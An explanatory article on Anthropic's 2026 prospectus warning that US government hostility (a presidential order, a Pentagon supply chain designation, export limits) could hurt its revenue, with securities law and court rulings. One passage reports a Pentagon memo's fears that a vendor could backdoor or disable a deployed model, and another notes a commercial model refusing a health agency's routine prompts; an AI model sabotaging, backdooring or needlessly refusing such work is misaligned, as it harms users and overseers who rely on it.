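# Anthropic's warning to investors that the US government's stance could hurt its business

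## The October 2026 warning and how a prospectus states risk

On 2 October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company then preparing to sell shares to the public, had warned investors about the US government. Reuters had seen the company's prospectus, the document that describes a business to potential investors. According to its story, which Business Standard ran as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic wrote that government attitudes toward the company and its technology could affect its wider business, including its dealings with commercial customers and partners. It listed actions the government had already taken and said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". It also wrote that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm"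 whatever their outcome, through bad press and the doubts of customers, partners, employees and investors.

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chat application and businesses build into their own software. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. When it began the process of going public in June 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) put it ahead of its rivals OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and credited the lead largely to its early focus on selling to companies. By the end of September, Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months.

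The warning was based on three government actions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk to national security under two laws that let the government exclude a supplier from contracts. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to ensure it complied. The department later lifted those restrictions, but Anthropic told investors that something similar could happen again.

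### From confidential draft to public filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US securities markets. A company files a registration statement on Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public, and the prospectus is the main part of that filing. Confidential submission lets SEC staff comment on a draft before the public can see it. The company must then publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

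Reuters saw the prospectus during that confidential period. The version it saw cannot have been the 1 June text, because the export restrictions came later that month. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that Anthropic had just sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against them. So by October the company had revised its account of the government at least once.

The filing became public on 26 October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that its information is incomplete and may change. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026) that Anthropic also listed in this version a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for AI models before their release, and the chance that competition authorities would look into its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft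 and Broadcom. Anthropic also warned that its political positions could draw selective treatment.

A first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's first amendment, filed on 2 November, updated the accounts. The company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The SEC declared the registration effective the next day, and the company priced its shares at $83 within hours (Anthropic, 2026). The effective date matters legally because buyers who believe that a registration statement misled them can sue over what it contained then.

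### What a risk factor is for

The passage Reuters reported is a risk factor, a disclosure of something that could harm the company or the value of its shares. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, the rulebook for what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The company must put each risk under a descriptive heading and explain concisely how it affects the business or the shares. The SEC discourages risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them anyway must place them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of no more than two pages.

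The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus begins on page 26. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. They include competition and regulation, as in most prospectuses, but also "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology the company sells, and the possibility that the whole insurance industry could not cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Before the filing became public, CNBC reported that it would also address public hostility to AI, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

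Much of the length comes from liability law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact without which the rest was misleading. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. The company has very few defences, such as showing that the buyer already knew the truth or that the shares fell for an unrelated reason. Directors and underwriters (the banks that manage the sale) can also escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to Rijo, and each had its own reasons to want known dangers disclosed.

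In 1995 Congress shielded many forecasts by public companies from lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them, but it excluded initial public offerings. Companies selling shares for the first time must instead rely on a doctrine developed by judges, called "bespeaks caution", under which a sufficiently specific warning can defeat the claim that an optimistic statement misled investors. In a leading case from 1993, a federal appeals court threw out a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus had warned them in detail that the casino might fail to repay. The court said that a vague, all-purpose disclaimer would not have been enough.

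All this pushes a company to warn about many risks and to be specific about the ones it knows best. The penalty for leaving out a risk that later comes true may be very large, while an unnecessary paragraph does almost no harm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz described S-1 filings as "mostly repetitious boilerplate" but added that some parts still matter. The passage on the government seems to be one of them. No other company could have copied it, because it concerns orders that named Anthropic and restrictions on two of its products.

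### What "may" can cover

The phrase "may experience material revenue losses" can describe the present as well as the future. A company can write that something may happen when it has not happened, when it has begun on a small scale, or when the company cannot yet tell.

Courts have disagreed about whether a company misleads investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. The federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled in 2021 that investors could pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for continuing to refer them to warnings about possible security failures after, they alleged, it had discovered a serious one. The same court took a similar view in 2023 of Facebook, which had written that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when, according to the investors, it knew that the firm Cambridge Analytica had already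 misused such data. An appeals court in Ohio had leaned toward the opposite view in 2015, reasoning that risk warnings concern the future and that a sensible reader would not take them as reports on the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. These suits concerned the periodic reports of companies already on the stock market, under a different statute from the one that governs a first share sale, but lawyers who draft a prospectus write with them in mind.

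Anthropic's warning described the government's actions as past events and used "may" only for their financial effect. This avoids the most obvious form of the problem, which is presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Readers can therefore take the warning as the company's own statement, made under threat of liability, that the February order, the designation and the June restrictions took place. They can also infer that the company and its lawyers thought these facts might matter to a reasonable investor, which is roughly the test for "material" that the Supreme Court set in 1976.

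Inferring a probability from the passage is much harder. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its likelihood and the size of its effect, weighed together. Suppose a company sees a 2% chance of losing half its sales and a 50% chance of losing 2% of them. The expected loss is 1% of sales in both cases, and a careful lawyer might include both risks in much the same words, leaving an investor unable to tell which risk was more likely.

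The passage also doesn't settle whether Anthropic had already lost business when Reuters saw it, some seven months after the February order. "Material" allows for losses too small to matter to investors, and "attributable" makes the answer depend on why the business was lost. A customer that picks another supplier may never explain why, and the reason could just as well be price or the quality of a rival's model. Readers can't rely on the SEC to have checked the passage, since the cover of the prospectus states that the commission has not passed upon the document's accuracy or adequacy.

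Anthropic was less guarded in its court fight over the designation. It argued that it needed relief quickly and that government retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, as MLex reported in *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. The two statements do not contradict each other, but the company made them for different purposes. A party asking a judge for urgent relief has to show that serious harm is coming, and gains from a high estimate. A company selling shares wants to disclose enough to protect itself without scaring off buyers. Both statements are the company's own claims, and neither measures what happened to its sales.

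### Less than 1% of revenue

Companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn investors that a change in policy could hurt them. Reuters made this point in its report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), and gave the rocket company SpaceX as an example. According to the report, SpaceX said in the filing for its own share sale that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business, and that if they worsened, it could find it materially harder to keep existing work and win new work. SpaceX went public in June 2026, as CBS News noted in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so investors had seen such a warning in a very large offering only months before Anthropic's.

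The resemblance is partly superficial. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the government, and the danger it described is the ordinary one of losing a big customer. Anthropic said that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. If that share held in the third quarter of 2026, agencies accounted for less than $170 million of the company's $17.0 billion in revenue. Losing all of those contracts would make little difference to its accounts. Anthropic did give the usual cautions about selling to agencies, including that the government might change its view of the company or its technology. But a loss in the billions, which Anthropic claimed in court, would have to come from private customers, and the government has several ways of reaching them.

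The most direct way the government's stance could hurt Anthropic's business is through companies that work for the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, describes the designation as "effectively banning agencies and government contractors from doing business with the company", and says it would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars if no judge had stepped in. EFF's description is broader than the two statutes, which cover what the government buys, directly or through its contractors, but not everything a contractor does in its private business. The practical effect could still be close to what EFF describes. For example, an engineering firm that earned a third of its income from the Pentagon and used Claude to write software would have a lot to lose by misjudging the rule and relatively little to lose by switching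 to another model. Its lawyers might well tell it to switch, even if they thought the law would let it keep using Claude.

Partners are exposed in the same way, and Anthropic has few substitutes for them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services and supply computing power to run it, and all three hold Pentagon contracts. If one of them had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic might lose a sales channel and a supplier at once. Rijo put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Anthropic would still owe this money if customers left, so a modest fall in sales would hurt it more than it would hurt a company with flexible costs.

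The government can also restrict the product itself through export rules, even if it is not a customer. The June restrictions affected far more than foreign buyers because Anthropic chose to disable the two models for everyone, including American companies with no connection to defence. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that there was "regulatory risk" in AI companies and that anyone betting on them should have expected government intervention. That is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but it does less to explain the actions Anthropic described to its investors, most of which the government aimed at one company.

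Of the ways the government's stance could hurt Anthropic, reputational harm is the vaguest and probably the hardest to prevent. Even if a court sets aside an order, a customer may already have signed a long contract with a competitor while the case was pending, which may be why the company warned of this harm regardless of the outcome. According to Nolan, the public filing gives some examples: customers might delay a purchase, abandon it, or ask for extra protections in their contracts. Those protections would not show up as lost revenue. For example, a bank might keep paying the same amount for Claude but insist on the right to leave without penalty if the government acts again, which would make Anthropic's future revenue from it less certain.

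## The February 2026 order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Claude, which its defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The fullest record of the government's relationship with Anthropic and its collapse is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The order begins with a long account of the facts, nearly all of them undisputed.

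### Claude in government before the dispute

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security work. Anthropic trained them to handle classified material that the ordinary Claude might refuse, according to *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed in a separate case in Washington. The Pentagon got the models through other companies' platforms. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) named Amazon and Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software, as two of them. Anthropic says the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

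The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, approved Claude at the highest security levels for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified data. In July the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. In August Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

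Anthropic makes every customer accept a usage policy, which lists what they may not do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

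The Pentagon granted the clearance and signed the July agreement with both restrictions in place. The only problem the court described involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found in 2025 that the commercial model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The government's lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly, although nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

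### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

Anthropic says the Pentagon changed its position in September 2025, while the two were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its three million personnel access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift every restriction and sign a clause that would let the department, and any company working on its contracts, put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic was willing to give up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael had spent much of his career in Silicon Valley, and Fortune (2026) called him the Pentagon's "most aggressive public combatant" in the dispute.

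On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause a rule for every supplier in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026). The memorandum called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. It also told staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend). This must have made a compromise harder, since exempting Anthropic would now mean making an exception to a policy Hegseth had signed.

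Distrust also grew after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, reportedly with some help from Claude through Palantir. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The episode still seems to have alarmed officials. Michael later recalled the moment when defence leaders realised how much they relied on Claude and that they might lose it (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

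Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department, and every other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Michigan Public (2026) noted that early press reports differed on what Hegseth had threatened. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it in court.

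### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) divided its powers of compulsion into two kinds. The first lets the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, which it does regularly. This would not have helped the Pentagon much, because it already had Claude and objected only to the terms. The second lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have hardly tested how far it goes.

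Whether the Defense Production Act could be used to override Anthropic's restrictions depends on what counts as the product. The government could say that Claude without the restrictions is the same model sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service, so the government would be demanding something the company doesn't sell to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was certain to win, but that the breadth of the law arguably favoured the government. An order to retrain Claude to remove its safety behaviour would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* quotes one expert as saying that either demand would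 be "without precedent" in the history of the act.

The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act. The threat still had some force, since refusing a formal order is a crime and Rozenshtein expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and sue at once. The law was due to expire in September 2026, but the administration was still using it in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

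Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The argument is good but not quite decisive, because an army can depend on a product while distrusting its maker, and that distrust matters more as the dependence grows.

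### Who decides how the military uses AI

The Pentagon argued mainly that making policy is the job of elected government. Michael told reporters in February that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and that a company that adds its own limits is taking over that job. He said that surveillance law had been through that process and that the department had had rules on autonomous systems for years. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called its request to Anthropic "simple" and "common-sense".

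Michael also made a practical argument, asking what a base should do about a swarm of drones that arrives faster than people can react. It may be unclear whether a contract that bans lethal autonomy allows an automated defence, and nobody wants to settle that during an attack. Anthropic was willing to discuss exceptions, but Michael told Pirate Wires that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department" or predict the future. He also said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time when it needed an exception. Anthropic says it never asked for any role in approving operations, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions.

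Some critics of the government accept part of this case. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, thought that Hegseth's later actions were unlawful, but agreed that a vendor able to restrict uses during an operation is a single point of failure, whatever its intentions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the same worry central to a defence of the Pentagon. Anthropic's technical inability to switch Claude off during a battle answers part of this worry, but a military that honours its contracts would still have to consider whether a planned use broke one.

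Anthropic based its argument about weapons on the model's limits. Language models make mistakes, and a mistake in a weapon that picks its own targets could kill civilians or American troops. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The company had a reasonable claim to be heard on this point because it had trained and tested the model and knew its failures better than most of its customers did.

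Anthropic argued that a promise to keep surveillance "lawful" would not rule out monitoring the whole population. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant. Any one of these records reveals little, and combining them for the whole population would once have taken a huge staff, but AI could do it automatically. The practice might be legal only because legislators never imagined that anyone could do it.

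This weakens Michael's argument from democracy, since Congress had not really decided the matter. But he could fairly reply that Congress should decide it, and that a software supplier should not do so in the meantime. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set the rules. Anthropic's best answer is that a company is not making law when it declines to sell something. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose suppliers closer to its own views, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch.

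Neither side seems to have had a specific forbidden use in mind. A Pentagon official told Semafor that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its restrictions had not affected a single mission. The dispute was probably more about the future and who would set the terms for the next supplier. The day after the talks broke down, OpenAI announced a classified contract with the Pentagon and said it included limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted doubts about how much those limits added, because the limits seemed to depend on existing law and on Pentagon policies that the government can change. If so, the Pentagon could accept restrictions as long as it controlled them.

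### The two directives of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on his social network, Truth Social, telling every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. He said the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies "like the Department of War" would get six months to phase the products out, but he didn't say which other agencies qualified. The order placed no duty on private customers. In the same post, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during the phase-out.

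Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. It contained three instructions:

- The Pentagon was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security.
- No contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.
- Anthropic was to go on serving the Pentagon for no more than six months while the department moved to another provider.

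The first and third of these concerned the Pentagon's own purchasing. The second purported to bind private companies in all their dealings with Anthropic, including those with no military purpose. The Pentagon issued its formal designations in March. The California court set one aside in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

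The six-month phase-out was practical for a department that had built Claude into its operations, but it also made the claim of danger harder to believe. Endrias and Rozenshtein cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that US forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's post. It would be odd to rely on a supplier that might sabotage military systems during those strikes, or to keep using it until late August.

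### Which agencies acted

Many agencies began to comply on the same Friday, and others followed over the next week. The table lists the civilian agencies whose actions appear in the California court's ruling. The last column shows whether the court found that the agency had made a final decision or that Anthropic had failed to prove it had.

| Agency | What it did | Final decision? |
|---|---|---|
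| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for agencies | Yes |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Yes |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced the end of all use | Yes |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model and prohibited its use | Yes |
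| Treasury | Ended all use and removed the models within the week | Yes |
| Department of Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Issued stop-work orders through its nuclear security agency | Yes |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude | Unproven |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | Unproven |
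| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to pull Claude and make it inaccessible | Unproven |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Unproven |
| Department of Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products from several offices' systems | Unproven |

The Pentagon moved more slowly. In early March its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

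The State Department's instruction to stop using Claude gave its reason as "per POTUS", meaning the president, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was acting at Trump's direction. The government's lawyers later described the civilian agencies' decisions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models, which is hard to reconcile with those statements. None of the agencies seems to have made its own assessment of Claude first, and most of those that made final decisions acted within hours. This speed is perhaps the episode's most useful fact for investors, because it shows how little warning Anthropic would get if a president did something similar again. The Securities and Exchange Commission also stopped using Claude, about three months before Anthropic sent it the draft prospectus.

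### How the contractor ban reached private customers

The government can stop buying from a supplier it dislikes. Section 3252, the procurement law that Hegseth used, also lets the Pentagon tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on a national security system. Both measures concern work that the government pays for. Hegseth's ban also covered everything else a contractor did with its own money. The California court called it a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the businesses that trade with it.

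Suppose a food manufacturer earns 2% of its sales from army bases and uses Claude to answer customers' emails. The emails have nothing to do with the army, but if the company followed Hegseth's post literally, it would have to stop either using Claude or selling to the army. Suppose it also buys payroll software built on Claude from a small firm. That firm sells nothing to the military, so the ban doesn't cover it. The manufacturer's lawyers may still ask the firm to switch to another model, since they can't be sure that paying for Claude through someone else is safe. Anthropic could lose both customers even though the government has never paid either of them for AI.

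The ban on "any commercial activity" also covered sales to Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that, read literally, the post required Amazon and Google to stop supplying the company's computing power. When the government wanted comparable limits on companies that used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications maker, Congress passed a law to impose them.

Anthropic told its customers the same day that Hegseth had no power to do this. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company wrote that a designation could affect only contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, not their other work. Law firms were more cautious. Venable published an alert, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), and the court noted that several firms had suggested contractors might want to reconsider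 their relationship with Anthropic. The Pentagon has wide freedom in choosing whom it hires, so it could enforce the ban by passing over a company for its next contract without giving a reason the company could challenge.

The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than the post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the post's wider ban, and its lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant the ban literally because he lacked the authority to impose it. But at a hearing in March they had refused to agree to an injunction against the ban, and Hegseth had still not withdrawn it when the court ruled in August.

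## The first supply chain designation and the California ruling

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk under Section 3252. The company received the letter, dated the same day, on 4 March. Reuters, reporting on the prospectus, dated the designation to February, presumably because Hegseth had announced it in a post on 27 February. But Section 3252 requires several steps before a designation, and the Pentagon's paperwork for them dates almost entirely from the week after the post. Anthropic sued in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin eventually set the designation aside.

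### What Section 3252 allows

Congress passed Section 3252 of the United States Code, titled *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack through their components. The section lets the defence secretary and the heads of the army, navy and air force keep a supplier out of certain purchases. They can reject its bid for a contract and tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor. The power covers only national security systems, such as those that gather intelligence, command forces or form part of a weapon, and technology bought for inclusion in them. It does not let the secretary control what civilian agencies buy.

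The United States Code defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it, disrupt it or make it work less well. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described these adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, a summary of the lawsuit in a University of Michigan database, Anthropic was still the only American company with this designation in September 2026.

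Before using the power, the secretary must:

- consult procurement officials or others with relevant knowledge;
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
- notify the relevant committees of Congress, with a summary of the risk assessment and a discussion of the less intrusive measures the department considered.

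A Pentagon regulation also requires a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress removed that requirement from the statute in December 2024, but the regulation still contained it when Hegseth acted.

Unlike the usual procedure for barring a contractor, Section 3252 does not provide for notice and a chance to respond first. Lin supposed that Congress left out these protections because it expected most targets to be hostile foreigners, who have no constitutional right to a hearing.

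### Michael's four-page memorandum

The government's whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's post. Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months and was still doing so. Some of his reasons concerned the technology and others the company's behaviour. The table lists each reason and what became of it, according to the August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

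| Michael's reason | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation | Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a deployed model, and the government dropped the claim |
| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data | Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that deployed models do not change |
| Claude is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The government kept a narrower version about future models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models |
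| Anthropic's usage restrictions went beyond the law and gave it an "operational veto" | The government kept this reason, but Lin held that an open contract term is not sabotage |
| Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations | Michael later explained that he meant its offer to consider exceptions by telephone |
| Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and grown hostile in the press | The government kept this reason, and Anthropic used it as evidence of retaliation |
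| Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations | The government kept this reason, which came down to one executive's remark to a contractor |

The claim about disabling Claude was the most alarming of these, and the government soon abandoned it. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to the model was not the department's "true concern".

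Anthropic's evidence about how it supplies the Pentagon explains the retreat. The company delivers a finished model and cannot alter it or shut it down afterward. To make changes, it must train a new model. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test that model on prompts resembling the intended work before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

The government's remaining concern was what it called model poisoning, in which Anthropic might build a hidden fault into a future version. That is possible, since testers can miss a fault that appears only in circumstances they did not think to try. But the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. Michael also mentioned an audit of the Anthropic software already in use, but the government never claimed that the audit had found anything.

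### The March injunction

Anthropic filed its lawsuit on 9 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 26 March required the government to stop carrying out the designation and both February directives while the case continued. Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and "Orwellian", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). She delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court for an emergency stay, but it never did. The Section 3252 designation was therefore in force for only about a month, which limits what Anthropic's later sales can show about its commercial effects.

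On 27 August Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic by summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the two sides do not dispute any fact that would change the result. By then the government had filed its full record. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the 30 July hearing, reported Lin's view that the government's position had, if anything, got worse since March.

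### The free speech claim

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

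The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a company's position in a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had also explained its position to the public. Amodei published a long essay in January that discussed AI in surveillance and weapons. He then gave an interview to *The New York Times* on 12 February and issued his statement of refusal on 26 February. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that bargaining with the government can raise matters of great public concern. In 2024 it let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York official had punished its gun advocacy by pressing insurers to drop the group. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic resembles that case fairly closely, since it also worked through other companies.

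The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech. Lin cited a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, who said the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's dangers. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment.

Motive is usually the hardest part of such a claim to prove, but the officials had put much of the evidence in writing. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Trump and Hegseth issued their directives the day after Amodei's statement, and both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and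 Amodei had offered to help with a move to another supplier. She thought announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun made little sense except to make an example of the company.

The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. It argued that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the trouble began only when it refused "all lawful uses". Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a high security clearance and consistent praise. Nobody in the record had described the company as untrustworthy until the dispute reached the press. She also relied on a statement by the government's lawyers that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, which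 she read as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing.

That last inference is probably the weakest part of the ruling. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied the threat to the contract terms. Newspapers were already covering the dispute by then, so speech could still have been a motive, but an appeals court might conclude that the refusal was a sufficient motive by itself. That defence, however, damages the government's case on national security. If signing would have prevented the designation, the Pentagon was using the designation as a bargaining tool, which Section 3252 does not permit.

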